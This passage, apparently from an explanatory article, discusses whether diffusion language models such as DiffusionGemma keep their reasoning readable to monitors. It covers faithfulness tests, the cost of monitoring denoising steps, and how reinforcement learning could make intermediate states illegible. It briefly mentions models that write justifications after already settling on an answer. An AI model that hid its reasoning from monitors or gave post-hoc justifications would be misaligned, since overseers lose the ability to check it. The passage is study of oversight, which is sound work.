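The evidence is a correlation over a small set of problems, and problem difficulty could affect both measurements. Inserting random tokens also doesn't show whether the model used the reasoning, because the answer may change simply because the surrounding text has become nonsense. Replacing a correct calculation with a fluent but wrong one would help distinguish use of the reasoning from disruption by nonsense. If the answer followed the wrong calculation, the model must have used it.

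Autoregressive models can also settle on an answer early and then write a justification for it, but they write the answer after the reasoning, so the reasoning is at least available when they produce the answer. In a diffusion model, the answer's position in the text doesn't show when the model chose it, so determining the timing requires a saved record of the denoising steps.

Even saving only the top token at each position, 12 denoising steps produce 3,072 tokens of intermediate text for every 256 tokens of output. Engels and colleagues point out that monitoring this text would require much longer and more expensive prompts, and they haven't tried it in a working system.

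### Models with other training

Several features of DiffusionGemma make its vectors more likely to be readable. Each vector is an average of word embeddings, which keeps it close to the directions that represent words. The model also started from Gemma 4 and was trained further on less than 10% as many tokens as Gemma 4 was, so it had relatively little opportunity to develop a different internal language.

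Diffusion training usually applies a single step to a corrupted text and compares the result with the original, which pushes every intermediate output towards ordinary language. Training that ran several steps and adjusted all of them to improve the final result would also reward intermediate outputs for being useful to later steps, whether or not a person could understand them.

DiffusionGemma's training already includes some pressure of this kind. After the initial fine-tuning, a second stage rewarded good answers and trained the model to reach them in fewer steps. The number of tokens per forward pass rose from 5 to nearly 20, and the answers became about half as long. Both changes make the model faster, but they leave a monitor with fewer intermediate states and less text for the same problem. The transparency tests used the model after this stage, so their reassuring results cover that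 amount of reinforcement learning, but they don't cover the larger amounts that a frontier developer might use.

Sheffield and colleagues doubt that methods for reading vectors can fully replace a written chain of thought, and they expect those methods to become less effective as models grow. They also have reservations about models that pass only tokens between steps. An autoregressive pass adds one token, which can carry at most 18 bits with a vocabulary of 262,144, while a pass that writes 256 tokens can carry up to 4,608 bits. They discuss a stricter rule that would count a step as readable only if it writes few tokens, in which case LLaDA and Dream could lose their low-depth status. They left this rule out of their main definition, although they suspect that diffusion models will produce less legible reasoning than autoregressive ones, especially at scale and after heavy reinforcement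 learning.
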